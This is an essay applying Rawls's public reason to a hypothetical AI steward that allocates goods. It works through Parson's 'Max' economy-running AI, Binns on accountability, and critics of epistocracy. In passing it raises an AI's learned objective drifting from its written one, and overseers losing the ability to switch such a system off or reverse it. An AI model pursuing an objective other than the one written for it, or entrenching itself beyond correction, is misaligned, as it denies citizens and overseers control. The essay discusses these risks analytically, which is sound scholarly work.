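# Public reason and an AI steward's criteria for allocating resources

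## What public reason is and what it would ask of an AI that allocates resources

Public reason is the standard that the rules of a shared political life should be justifiable to everyone who has to live under them, including people who disagree about religion, morality and what makes a life go well. The idea has roots in Hobbes, Kant and Rousseau, and the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) gave it the form that most later writers either adopt or argue with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* entry places the standard between requiring that people have agreed to a rule and requiring only that the rule be correct. Under public reason, a rule must be one that people could reasonably accept, even if they never agreed to it and don't think it the best one on offer.

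An AI steward is an AI system with authority to allocate goods, services or income among the members of a society. No system has so wide a remit yet, but *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns 2017) describes organisations that defer to automated systems over housing and credit with little or no human input. A steward needs allocative criteria, which are features of people or situations that count for or against someone receiving a good. The usual criteria are need (how badly off a person is without the good), desert (what the person has earned by effort or contribution) and equality (each person's claim to as much as anyone else). A steward also needs a weighting, which is the set of numbers or rules that fix how much each criterion counts when they conflict. If it acquires its criteria and weighting through training, it has a learned objective, the goal it actually pursues,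 which may differ from the goal its makers wrote down. Could anyone justify that objective, and the resulting decisions, to all the people subject to them?

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that choosing the criteria for an AI that allocates educational opportunities is a judgment about justice rather than an engineering decision. Some researchers have further concluded that justifiability should itself be an aim in building AI. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) counts among them Gabriel and Keeling, who argued in 2025 that principles produced by a fair process and open to public justification should regulate AI systems. Whether a steward could meet that demand depends on Rawls's fairly specific account of public justification.

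### Power that reasonable citizens could endorse

Rawls starts from two facts about democracies. The first is that free institutions produce lasting disagreement among reasonable comprehensive doctrines, his term for religious, moral or philosophical views of life as a whole, and only the oppressive use of state power could end that disagreement. The second is that political power is always coercive, and in a democracy it belongs to the citizens, who hold it in equal shares and use it on one another. People mostly enter a political society by birth and leave it by death, so the right to emigrate does not justify imposing a rule on someone who objects to it. Rawls therefore asks what reasons could entitle people who disagree this deeply to force one another to comply.

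In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) proposes the liberal principle of legitimacy, which holds that the exercise of political power is legitimate only when it accords with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational, "can endorse in the light of their common human reason". In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) applies the same idea to officials, who act properly only when they sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer for their action are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons. He applies this criterion of reciprocity both to the constitutional structure and to the particular statutes that legislators enact under it.

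The standard is less demanding than unanimity. On Rawls's account, citizens who lose a vote may still think the winning law is not the most reasonable one, but it binds them if officials and citizens argued and voted on grounds that all could see as reasonable. Likewise, a steward would not have to persuade everyone that its allocation was the right one.

The steward would also not have to satisfy every objector. Public reason addresses reasonable citizens, in a technical sense of "reasonable". Such citizens are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them, even when this disadvantages them, if others will do the same. They also accept that honest people who reason well will go on disagreeing about ultimate values, and accept what this implies for the use of political power. Someone who bargains hard for their own advantage may be rational without being reasonable in this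 sense. This idealised standard determines whose objections can defeat a rule. A man who rejects a steward's housing rule because it gives flats to families of another race has no veto, but a woman who rejects it because it treats her as less than an equal has an objection of the right kind, which the steward's defenders must answer.

### Reasonable disagreement about weights

Rawls attributes lasting disagreement to the burdens of judgment, the ordinary obstacles that stop conscientious people from reaching the same conclusion. Evidence is often complex and conflicting, and concepts are vague at the edges. People's whole life experience shapes how they read evidence and rank values, and no two people have the same experience. Questions often have different kinds of considerations on both sides, and any set of institutions has room for only some of the values people cherish.

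The burden of judgment that matters most for a steward is that people who agree completely about which considerations are relevant, Rawls writes, "may disagree about their weight". If a steward has subsidised flats to assign, two citizens may both accept that the risk of homelessness and the years spent in the queue should count. One thinks time in the queue should count for a lot, because people have planned their lives around it. The other thinks that a long wait in tolerable lodgings gives someone only a weak claim against a person about to sleep in a car. Neither is ignorant or selfish, and it is hard to think of a fact that would settle the matter. Rawls says this does not imply scepticism, because there may be a right answer even if reasonable people fail to agree on it.

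Human institutions often handle this by leaving the weights vague. A system that ranks applicants has less room to do so, because any consistent ranking implies some rate at which years in the queue trade against risk, even if nobody chose it.

Public reason can accommodate a good deal of this sort of disagreement, because Rawls never tied it to one theory of justice. The 1997 essay draws its content from a family of political conceptions of justice. Every member of the family lists basic rights, liberties and opportunities, gives them special priority over claims about the general good, and provides all citizens with adequate all-purpose means to use their freedoms. Rawls's own theory, justice as fairness, is one member. Readers so often mistook it for the whole family that he complained about this in a 1998 letter to his publisher, reprinted in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*.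 The members differ in their principles and in how they balance the principles they share.

Several weightings of need, desert and equality could presumably each belong to some reasonable conception of justice, so an AI steward's makers would not have to find the single correct weighting. But citizens or their representatives choose among reasonable options by voting, which is part of what makes the resulting law legitimate, and training an AI has no obvious equivalent to that vote.

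Rawls adds two restrictions that bear directly on a steward's criteria. The first is that each conception should be complete, meaning that its political values, once ordered, give a reasonable answer to all or nearly all questions of constitutional essentials and basic justice without help from anyone's religion or philosophy of life. Philosophers call public reason incomplete when public reasons can't settle a question. The second restriction concerns desert. Rawls accepts that people in an office should be qualified for it and that everyone should have a fair chance to acquire the qualifications. He excludes distribution according to moral worth of character, which he calls neither feasible nor a political aim. In his later restatement he also protects entitlements that people earn by their efforts under publicly known rules. A steward could therefore honour what people had earned under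 announced terms, but it would step outside public reason if it allocated resources by its own estimate of who was a good person, even if the estimate was accurate.

### Which of a steward's choices fall within scope

Rawls confined public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. In *Political Liberalism* (2005), he explains that constitutional essentials concern the political rights and liberties that a written constitution might reasonably include. Matters of basic justice concern the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and social institutions and how they fit together. They cover questions of economic and social justice that a constitution leaves out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include the principles regulating the distribution of income and wealth.

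Rawls divides questions of distribution between constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. He counts a social minimum that meets every citizen's basic needs as a constitutional essential. The difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, is more demanding, and he treats it only as a matter of basic justice. One of his reasons is that observers can tell far more easily whether a society has secured its essentials than whether it has achieved its aims for distribution, which takes inference from complex social and economic information. Auditors of an AI steward could likewise check fairly readily that no household had fallen below the minimum. Both the steward and its critics would find it much harder to establish whether the inequalities above that line most benefited the least advantaged.

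The overall objective of a steward with a wide remit seems to fall well within the scope of public reason. Rawls treats the basic structure as a special subject because of its effect on people's prospects over a complete life. An objective that governed income, housing and medical care for a whole population would shape those prospects about as much as tax, property and welfare law do together. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the principle of legitimacy to an AI with governing authority in this way. The argument depends on the breadth of the steward's remit, though. Rawls placed most legislation outside the strict requirement, including many tax and property laws and the funding of parks and museums, though he conceded that such laws often touch on fundamental questions. A system that divided a museum budget would probably be exempt. Kent Greenawalt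 has doubted that anyone can draw the line coherently, since almost everything a government does has some effect on rights or on the distribution of resources.

It is less clear whether public reason covers single decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* entry sorts theories by how specific the things that need justifying are. Rawls's theory is coarse-grained and covers constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice. Jonathan Quong requires public justification for laws. Gerald Gaus requires it separately for each law that does not interact strongly with others, so a smoking ban and a corn subsidy need separate justifications. Others, including Charles Larmore and Thomas Nagel, extend public reason to every exercise of coercive power, which would presumably include an order about one person's benefits. Binns goes further and includes private decision-makers,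 such as a bank whose software refuses a customer a loan.

A strict Rawlsian has a principled reason to resist the finer grain. Rawls separates distributive justice from what he calls allocative justice, the problem of dividing a given bundle of goods among people whose needs and preferences are known and who did nothing to produce it. He rejects allocative justice as a model for society because citizens cooperate to produce the goods they claim. If the background institutions are fair and everyone follows the public rules, he holds, the resulting distribution is just, or at least not unjust, and there is no further standard for judging who ended up with what. He gives the example of the basketball draft, in which the weakest teams pick first among new players each year. People judge whether the draft rule is fair, not whether each signing is.

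On that view, a steward's individual decisions would get their legitimacy from the rules they applied, so the steward would have to follow rules. A system that assessed each household afresh and moved money until the distribution fit a preferred pattern would be doing allocative justice. But this separation assumes that the rule exists apart from its applications, as in a statute that citizens can read. If a steward's working rule is a learned objective, there may be no text that records it accurately, and outsiders would have to infer it from the decisions. So even someone who accepts Rawls's narrow scope has a reason to look closely at individual cases, as evidence about the rule.

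### What may count as evidence

An agreement on principles of justice is of little use if people cannot agree on how to tell whether a policy satisfies them. Rawls therefore adds an agreement on guidelines of inquiry, which are rules of evidence and principles of reasoning for public questions. Citizens may rely on common-sense beliefs and forms of reasoning, and on the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his phrase "plain truths now widely accepted". Citizens may not rely on comprehensive doctrines, or on elaborate economic theories, such as those of general equilibrium, if economists still dispute them.

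The restriction follows from the principle of legitimacy. If the case for a rule depends on a theory that reasonable people reject, those people are living under someone else's theory, much as they would be under someone else's creed. Some ordinary designs for an AI steward would have trouble meeting this restriction. Any objective that trades equality against total output needs an estimate of how much less people will work as taxes rise. If economists disputed that estimate and the steward adopted one side's figure, it would be resting a matter of basic justice on a contested premise.

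The guidelines were written for arguments between people, and it is not obvious how to classify the output of a predictive model under them. Binns gives reasons for caution about accepting a model's results on the grounds that statistical forecasting is an accepted method. Anyone who deploys such a model takes a stance, usually unstated, on whether correlations without known causes are good enough, and on whether a machine-learned model deserves the standing of a scientific one or is closer to useful guesswork. Binns cites online lenders who track how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly, because these habits correlate with repayment. Even if the correlation is real, reasonable people dispute whether a citizen should lose a loan or a flat because of such habits.

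### Shared reasons and separate reasons

Philosophers who accept public reason disagree about whether everyone must accept a rule for reasons that everyone shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a general principle that leaves this open. A coercive law satisfies it when every member of the public has a sufficient reason to endorse the law, meaning a reason that something supports and nothing defeats. Consensus views require these reasons to be shared, and in the limiting case everyone has the same reason, while convergence views allow each person's reason to be different.

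Suppose a steward has a rule of giving every schoolchild a free lunch. Albert supports the rule because hungry children cannot compete on equal terms, and Betty supports it because food is a basic need. Each accepts that the other's reason is a good one, even if it is not the one that moves them. That is enough to justify the rule on a weak consensus view, which seems to have been Rawls's position. Suppose instead that Albert supports the lunches because his scripture commands the faithful to feed children, and Betty because her own, different religion does, and neither accepts the other's premise. If those are the only reasons available, the rule is justified on a convergence view but not on any consensus view.

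Defenders of convergence compare the second case to a trade of apples for bananas. Both people are better off by their own standards, and neither needs to share the other's tastes or even know them. Opponents of convergence reply that citizens who see only a mix of private reasons have no assurance that others are committed to reasoning together about fundamental matters.

Under convergence, the makers of a steward that can write might aim to have it offer each household the argument most persuasive to that household. Rawls called a version of this practice conjecture, in which one reasons from what one takes to be another person's doctrine to show that the person can accept a political conception. He allowed it on condition that speakers are sincere, avoid manipulation and say openly that they do not assert the premises themselves, but he did not count it as public reasoning.

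### Objective, prediction and decision

People who ask for a justification of an automated decision may be asking about the system's normative assumptions, its epistemic assumptions, or the refusal of a particular person. Binns distinguishes the first two. An example with invented numbers shows how the three differ.

An AI steward has one flat to allocate and two applicants. Its model estimates the first applicant's risk of becoming homeless at 60 per cent and the second's at 30. The first has waited two years and the second nine. If the steward's objective counts each year of waiting as five percentage points of risk, the second applicant's seven extra years count for 35 points, more than the 30-point difference in risk, so the second applicant gets the flat. If each year counts for four points, the extra years add only 28 and the first applicant gets it. Someone who objects to raising the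 weight from four points to five is disputing the objective, and will want reasons of justice.

Suppose instead that the weight stays at five but the model underestimated the first applicant's risk, which was really 70 per cent. The difference in risk becomes 40 points, and the flat should have gone to the first applicant. This complaint is about the prediction, and answering it requires evidence about error rates, the source of the data and the suitability of the method. Finally, the objective and the model might both be sound while the decision is wrong. A clerk may have entered nine years for a person who had waited five, or the applicant's situation may have had some feature that the criteria never anticipated. Answering one of these complaints does not answer the others. A very accurate forecast of homelessness, for example, does not justify counting a year at five points. And if the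 learned objective has drifted from the written one, a good public defence of the written objective may not justify the one the system actually uses.

An explanation is also different from a justification. An explanation describes how a decision came about, and a justification gives reasons why it was right by some standard. A bank can fully explain a refusal by describing its data, model and threshold, and the customer may understand all of it and still reject the bank's standard. Binns thinks a gap of this kind is likely whenever operators account for a system by norms that they endorse and the people affected do not. Letting the operator's standards prevail turns accountability into a rubber stamp, but letting each customer's standards prevail would allow anyone to block even a careful and accurate system. Binns proposes that both sides appeal to principles that all reasonable people could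 accept. Rawls illustrates the distinction with Michael Servetus, whom the Geneva authorities burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted him dead, but Calvin had no reason that Servetus, as a free and equal citizen, could reasonably have accepted.

It is less clear whether a decision can be publicly justified without being explained. This matters because an AI steward may be opaque, meaning that the people it affects cannot know how it reached a decision, whether because of secrecy, complexity or the nature of the model. On the general principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can have a sufficient reason to endorse a law even if nobody ever presents that reason and it is not common knowledge. An opaque steward with a good objective might then be publicly justified even if nobody could know that it was. Rawls's own account is harder to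 reconcile with this. He describes public justification as argument addressed to others, which proceeds from premises they could reasonably accept to conclusions they could also accept. He also treats publicity, the requirement that citizens be able to tell whether acceptable rules govern them, as a condition on principles of justice. Rost concludes that reasoning citizens cannot follow fundamentally compromises the "public" part of public reason.

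Rost also considers a way around the problem, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. On this view, subjects need only assess the authority's track record, not follow its reasoning, which is roughly how patients trust surgeons. But track records are easiest to judge when everyone agrees on what success is, as they do about surviving an operation. People disagree about how a steward should weigh need, desert and equality, so whether its record looks good depends on how the observer weighs them.

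The 1997 criterion requires officials to believe sincerely that the reasons they would give are sufficient. Officials who install a steward can meet that condition for the objective they wrote and debated. But if they cannot tell what objective the trained system pursues, their reasons support only the written objective, and they can only hope that the system pursues the same one.

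## Max: a thought experiment about an AI that runs the economy

In *Max* (2020), Edward Parson of the University of California, Los Angeles, asks whether an AI could run an economy better than markets do. He imagines a system, Max, with all the computing power the job could need. This assumption makes Max a useful test for public reason. A real allocation system may be impossible to justify to the people it affects simply because it is crude, but any problem justifying Max must come from its goals, its evidence or its right to decide.

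### What Max can do

Parson reopens a twentieth-century debate about whether a state could plan an economy. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1922 that planners could not allocate resources well, because the information they need exists only in the prices that competition produces. Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. Friedrich Hayek then argued that even if this worked in theory, conditions varied too much from place to place and changed too fast for any planner to keep up. Lange's last answer, published in 1967 after his death, was that computers had made the problem easy. Parson thinks nobody could have settled the debate at the time, because both sides were guessing about future machines.

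Parson therefore stipulates that Max can carry out any calculation that an economy of billions of people requires, and can optimise any objective that people specify well enough. Max also pursues exactly the function that people give it, so there is no gap between the written objective and a learned one. Parson assumes less about Max's data. He thinks firms' sensors and accounts probably hold most of what Max would need to know about production, but people's welfare is much harder to observe.

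He also keeps Max out of large parts of life. People choose what to consume, partly because those choices are close to basic liberties and partly because Max learns what people want from their choices. Goods are still scarce, so they have prices and people have budgets. Fewer people work than today, but many still do, and firms still exist.

### Quotas, prices and corrections

Parson considers three forms that Max's control could take. Under Quantity Max, the AI tells each firm what it will receive and what it must produce, as old-style central planners did. Unlimited computing would let Max match inputs and outputs, but managers could still cheat. A manager with a quota of 10,000 chairs can use thinner timber, sell some of the timber on the side or mistreat the staff, as long as Max can't detect it. Parson rejects Quantity Max for this reason and because it would intrude on liberty more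 than the other two forms would.

Price Max sets every price, including wages, and leaves firms to organise themselves. A manager who finds cheaper timber increases the firm's profit, so managers have a reason to look for it. The drawback is that Max must work out for itself what buyers and sellers would have revealed by trading.

Pigovian Max, the version Parson favours, lets people trade. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders. A buyer and seller settle on a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or subsidy that both can see before they commit. Max would tax diesel for its damage to the climate and subsidise products that spread useful knowledge. It would also remove monopoly profits.

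Adjusting prices is still coercive, even though it looks mild. Parson notes that Max would need exclusive authority over the transactions it covers, because people would otherwise trade around its prices, so the state would have to suppress black markets. Rawls's question about what entitles citizens to force one another to comply therefore applies to a price adjustment as much as to a quota.

This applies more strongly if Max treats each transaction separately. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $50 for a coat and the seller would accept $30. Any price in between allows the sale. If Max knew both limits, it could set the price at $33 for a poor buyer and $47 for a rich one, or take $8 of the $20 gain as tax, and the coat would still change hands. Parson sees this as a way to reduce inequality a little with every purchase and to raise taxes without discouraging any trade.

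Parson also sees a serious danger. Max might begin by charging firms whose managers make their workers miserable, which he calls an "unhappy worker tax". Someone might then want it to charge grumpy people, or people with unpopular religious beliefs. Public reason rules out charging people for their religious beliefs, because the charge would rest on a judgment about their comprehensive doctrine, and no weighting of need, desert and equality could justify it.

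### The objective as four numbers

Defenders of markets usually avoid saying what a good distribution is. They assume that people's choices reveal what is good for them, and they call an outcome efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing. A Max with modest aims could mostly avoid this too, by correcting for pollution and monopoly and then splitting the remaining gain from each sale equally between buyer and seller. But once it takes account of how rich the two parties are, it needs a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for the whole society.

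Parson divides the task of writing one into two parts. The first is to give Max a measure of each person's welfare. Observed choices are an unreliable guide, because people become addicted, act on impulse and fail to save. Parson suggests that everyone have a personal AI assistant, "Mini-Max", which would learn their considered interests through observation and conversation. It would pass on only what Max needs for pricing and keep the rest private.

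Max must then combine these measures. Parson thinks a liberal state has to use some kind of weighted utilitarian sum, and that four parameters could come close to specifying it: aversion to inequality, the discount rate on future outcomes, aversion to risk, and the weight of material consumption against other sources of welfare such as a healthy environment.

A small change in one of these numbers can reverse a decision. A standard formula in welfare economics weights an extra dollar for someone with consumption *c* by 1/*c*^η, where η measures aversion to inequality. If one household consumes $20,000 a year and another consumes $80,000, a dollar counts twice as much in the poorer household when η is 0.5 and four times as much when η is 1. If a price change would give the poorer household $1 for every $3 it cost the richer one, Max would reject it when η is 0.5 and make it when η is 1. The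 discount rate can matter just as much. Damage worth $1 million in fifty years counts as about $608,000 today at a rate of 1 per cent, and about $87,000 at 5 per cent.

Parson leaves the choice of these values to democratic politics. A legislature could enact and periodically revise them, candidates could argue over them, randomly selected citizens could deliberate about them, or an expert agency could set them under legislative guidance. He thinks the greatest risk is capture. Anyone who could tilt the objective even slightly would gain enormous wealth or influence, and Max's apparent neutrality might hide the manipulation. Restricting the public choice to a few broad numbers makes it harder to favour particular firms, but many technical steps separate those numbers from an actual price, and interested parties could try to influence any of them.

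The scheme leaves important questions about allocation open. It has no parameter for desert, which counts only to the extent that the market rewards effort and skill. Parson also declines to say how society should divide income once wages can no longer distribute most of it, though he calls the question supremely important. His utilitarian sum is contentious too, because it does not give basic liberties the priority that Rawls requires. Parson partly answers this objection by leaving people free to choose their jobs and purchases, but he admits that an AI with power over prices could still control people by setting the terms of everything they buy.

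### A baker asks for a justification

Binns offers the most direct argument for holding such a system to public reason. For Binns, one party is accountable to another for some conduct if it owes the other a justification and may face a sanction when the justification is inadequate. So if a baker asks why Pigovian Max has added a heavy charge to the diesel for her delivery van, the state that operates Max owes her reasons.

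Those reasons will depend on assumptions about evidence, such as how much harm a litre of diesel does, and about value, such as how much harm to future people matters. The operator and the baker may have different standards for both.

Neither side should simply get to impose its standards, as with the bank and the customer it refused. Binns points out that democracies already face this problem whenever they need common rules for people who disagree about values, and that they handle it through public reason. He concludes that the operator must defend the system by standards of evidence and value that all reasonable people could accept.

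The baker has to meet the same condition. Binns imagines a tenant whom landlords used to favour for his religion, and who finds housing harder to get after a rental agency removes that bias from its scoring system. The tenant is worse off, but he cannot complain in terms that others could accept. A baker who argued that her family had always paid less than other families would be in much the same position.

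Binns's argument implies that Max's operators should still give public reasons after a legislature has debated its four parameters, because lawmakers cannot foresee everything an automated system will do. Having to account for a particular system also makes its operators state its goals and the limits on how it pursues them, which may reveal possible violations of the law.

Benton (2022), in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, objects that shared values are the values of liberal societies, not neutral ones, and that a whole society can agree on something discriminatory. Benton wants each generation to audit the moral assumptions it takes for granted. The objection doesn't show that the baker and the state should argue from unshared values instead, which would be worse for minorities. But it counts against fixing Max's parameters for long periods, and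 Parson's periodic revisions would partly address it.

Binns's argument establishes what kind of reasons the two parties owe each other. He leaves the content of the shared standards to reflection among equal citizens, and does not claim that those standards will give a single answer to every question. The baker and the state might agree on all the relevant values and still have no way to decide whether her charge should be 40 or 60 cents a litre.

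### Where shared reasons run out

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think this gap defeats public reason for most automated decisions. Rawls expected public reasons to be complete on constitutional essentials, where citizens share enough to reach answers. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people who design and run automated systems face much more detailed questions. For example, if software predicts whether defendants will reoffend, someone has to decide how many people it may wrongly flag in order to miss fewer who will. That depends on what prison does to people's jobs and families and on how crime harms a community, and reasonable people disagree about all of it.

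They allow two exceptions. Public reasons may be sufficient within a fairly uniform group, such as the members of a profession, who share more premises than citizens at large. Public reasons may also be complete enough where a system has become part of the basic structure of society. They base the second exception on Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues that major institutions consist of people and technology working together, so an AI that changes how an institution distributes benefits and burdens is subject to principles of justice. He finds two grounds in Rawls for applying those principles. One is that some institutions maintain background justice by preventing many individually fair transactions from together leaving some people at the mercy of others. The other is that some institutions have a profound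 and pervasive effect on people's life chances. Gabriel thinks the AI systems that now decide on welfare, credit and insurance meet both conditions. Their operators would then need a public rationale for them, beyond private goals, and would have a duty to test them and explain their performance in nontechnical terms.

Max meets both conditions more clearly than any of Gabriel's examples. A system that adjusted every price to limit inequality would directly perform the task of background justice. Parson may not have intended Max as part of the constitution, but a society that adopted it could hardly treat its objective as ordinary policy.

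However, Gabriel's argument concerns scope, and reclassifying a question gives no new reasons for answering it one way or another. If reasonable people disagree about whether η should be 0.5 or 1 when they treat it as a technical setting, they will still disagree when they treat it as a matter of basic justice. Stone and Mittelstadt seem to concede too much here. They mention in a footnote that some philosophers doubt whether public reasons are complete even on fundamental questions.

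Micah Schwartzman's *The Completeness of Public Reason* (2004) makes the disagreement less damaging. It takes from Gerald Gaus a distinction between two kinds of incompleteness. Public reason is inconclusive when it fails to produce agreement, and indeterminate when it fails to give any citizen sufficient reason for a decision. Schwartzman thinks inconclusiveness is no defect, because public reason is meant to provide a framework for dealing with disagreement, not to end it. He considers indeterminacy more serious but much rarer, and argues that citizens can sometimes cope with it through second-order strategies, which are ways to reach a decision when the reasons are insufficient.

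One citizen may have good public reasons for setting η near 0.5 and another for setting it near 1, which makes public reason inconclusive. Probably nobody has a reason to prefer 0.71 to 0.72, so public reason is indeterminate at that level of detail, and settling the matter by a vote or a rounding rule would not be unjust. Similar problems can arise outside economics. *Death and Consensus Liberalism* examines the legal definition of death, which determines whether doctors may remove organs, and finds that Rawlsian public reason leaves a broad range of definitions open.

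Herlitz and Sadek (2021), in *Social choice, nondeterminacy, and public reasoning*, hold that independent criteria can eliminate unacceptable options even when they cannot select a single option. *Aggregating out of Indeterminacy* proposes using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective one, to choose in such cases. For Max, reasons of justice would rule out an objective that gave the poorest no weight, and citizens would then vote on the remaining objectives.

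That solution has critics. Cross and Besch (2019), in *Why Inconclusiveness is a Problem for Public Reason*, argue that once defenders of public reason specify what they mean by political legitimacy, a plurality of reasonable answers threatens it more than they admit. *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem* raises the more practical worry that incompleteness lets people argue publicly for whatever suits their private interests. A coal company could defend a high discount rate on respectable grounds, and a company that builds sea walls could defend a low one. If the stakes are as large as Parson expects, both companies would presumably hire good economists to make their case.

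The arguments therefore cover different choices. Gabriel's argument brings Max's remit and its four parameters within the scope of public reason, and Schwartzman's explains how a vote on the parameters could be legitimate without consensus. Stone and Mittelstadt's objection is strongest against the technical choices between the parameters and the individual charge, such as how to price a damaged wetland or when a profit counts as a monopoly profit. Legislators will never vote on most of these choices, and Stone and Mittelstadt warn that automation tends to shift them to outside specialists whom nobody authorised. Binns's argument applies best to the individual charge, where the baker can contest a factual error or a discriminatory ground even if she cannot show that 40 cents is the only right amount.

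### Competence and the right to rule

Someone might object that if Max would choose better technical settings than any committee, and perhaps better parameters too, citizens don't need to agree on them. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the general form of this argument, which is that political questions have true answers, only a few people know them, those who know should rule, and therefore the few should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or that only a few people know them, but neither reply would work against Max if the thought experiment stipulates its superior judgment.

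In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) accepts that some people know better than others but denies that knowing better gives them the right to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent. In Estlund's best-known example, if the Pope had direct access to God's will, it still would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he has that access.

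Like Rawls, Estlund lets only some objections block authority. A justification has to be acceptable to all qualified points of view, which may be mistaken but not crazy or vicious.

Max might overcome reasonable doubt on questions with a public test. If it forecast fuel shortages correctly for twenty years while human experts kept failing, a person who still denied its forecasting skill would begin to look unreasonable. But no such record could settle the right value of η, because observers would judge the results by their own views on inequality. Like the Pope in the example, an AI with perfect moral knowledge would be right, but people would have no publicly acceptable way to know it.

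Stone and Mittelstadt's version of the point does not depend on doubt about competence. Even if you are excellent with money and your friend admits to being hopeless with it, you have no right to manage your friend's finances. This goes further than Estlund's argument, because it would deny Max authority even where everyone recognised its competence. The argument is also easier to resist when applied to a steward, since a person can run their own finances badly without anyone else's help, but a society needs some common rule about pollution.

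*Authority and Expertise* reaches a restrictive conclusion without a requirement of general acceptability. It holds that an expert's authority has to compensate for the subject's unreliability, and that it fails if a policy of obeying the expert would expose the subject to very similar problems. Citizens who cannot judge economic policy may be equally unable to judge whether Max still deserves their obedience.

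Estlund's view still gives competence a role. He compares democracy with trial by jury, whose verdicts bind people even when they are wrong, because the procedure tends to find the truth and all qualified points of view can see that it does. A coin toss would be just as fair, but its result would bind nobody because it has no such tendency. So Max's skill could strengthen the authority of a democratic procedure that used it as an adviser, but Max could replace the procedure only if all qualified citizens could accept the replacement.

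### Models that no citizen can check

Rawls's limits on evidence allow uncontroversial science but exclude disputed economic theory. Applied to the diesel charge, they would easily admit the chemistry of burning diesel but not the monetary value of the resulting damage, since Parson describes current methods of estimating such values as crude and notes that scholars dispute their validity. He is confident that Max would produce better estimates, but these could still be controversial.

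Max's forecast of how drivers will respond to the charge is harder to classify. If it comes from a model that economists can't follow, they have no theory to dispute. Rawls's rule, taken literally, might then allow the forecast. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, which is to spare citizens from living under a theory they could reasonably reject.

Most citizens cannot check a vaccine trial either, and public reason does not require them to. On the most natural reading of Rawls's rule, they can reasonably rely on testimony because many researchers with different loyalties could have found fault with the evidence and have mostly come to agree. A citizen can observe that agreement without understanding the statistics. But when no outside expert can evaluate Max's model, the absence of criticism is no evidence that the model is sound.

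Max's operators could publish its forecasts in advance so that anyone could compare them with events, and independent teams could build rival systems to see whether they agreed. Either step would give citizens grounds to trust Max's predictions, though not its valuations. Parson also describes a method that avoids the disputed valuations, in which a political process sets a limit on some environmental burden and Max finds the price adjustments that keep the economy within that limit at the lowest cost. Citizens can debate the limit in ordinary terms and then see whether the economy stayed under it.

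Accurate prediction would not make every ground for allocating resources acceptable. Binns discusses a European Union court decision about insurance, in which being a woman correlated with careful driving but did not cause it. People may reasonably object to a price based on that correlation, however reliable it is. Binns is less concerned about opacity, and suggests that knowing what a system aims at can matter more than knowing how it works, as with a search engine that might favour either popular or authentic results. Publishing Max's four parameters would let people know its aims if, as Parson assumes, Max pursues them faithfully.

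### Whether anyone needs a steward

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic institutions should govern even a far future full of advanced AI. They strengthen Hayek's argument against central planning. AI may become very good at aggregating information, but much of the knowledge an economy depends on is tacit, and some of it may not exist until people face real prices and choose. They add that, without market failures, competitive markets reach outcomes that no planner could improve for one person without harming another, and governments can redistribute wealth to reach whichever of those outcomes they prefer. Even a superintelligent planner could at best reach the same outcomes more cheaply.

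Goldstein and Salib concede that democratic judgment will add less as AI forecasts improve, so their case for democracy depends less on voters' wisdom than on two other benefits. Elections would still let people remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies, which only requires voters to notice that things are going badly. Democracy also lets groups with conflicting values compromise. Goldstein and Salib would allow a superintelligent AI to propose policies and defend them in public, but would give it no special power to impose them.

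A defender of Max could accept most of this. Pigovian Max lets people trade, so it draws on the tacit knowledge that Goldstein and Salib value, and it intervenes where markets fail, as they want democratic governments to do. They also expect AI to make the harms of production easier to measure and corrective taxes more effective. The defender could add that redistribution requires somebody to decide who should receive how much, which markets do not do. A legislature that sets tax rates is already choosing a degree of aversion to inequality, usually without stating it, and publishing η might make that choice easier to challenge.

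Goldstein and Salib's reply about error correction is better. Opponents can read a tax law, and a new majority can repeal it. Max's adjustments would change with every transaction, and after some years few officials might remember how to run the economy without them. Parson proposes that legislators revise the parameters periodically, but this helps only if they can trace bad results to a parameter and can still switch Max off when the fault lies elsewhere.

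## Three children and one flute: whether need, desert and equality can be weighed neutrally

Parson gave Max no parameter for desert. A legislature that wanted to add one would have to decide how much weight to give desert relative to need and equality. An example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives a reason to doubt that any weighting would be neutral among the three.

### The quarrel over the flute

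In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen asks the reader to decide which of three children, Anne, Bob and Carla, should get a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no toys of his own. Carla spent months making the flute, and the other two turned up just as she finished. Nobody disputes these facts. You would probably give the flute to any one of the children if you heard only that child's case, but it is harder to choose after hearing all three.

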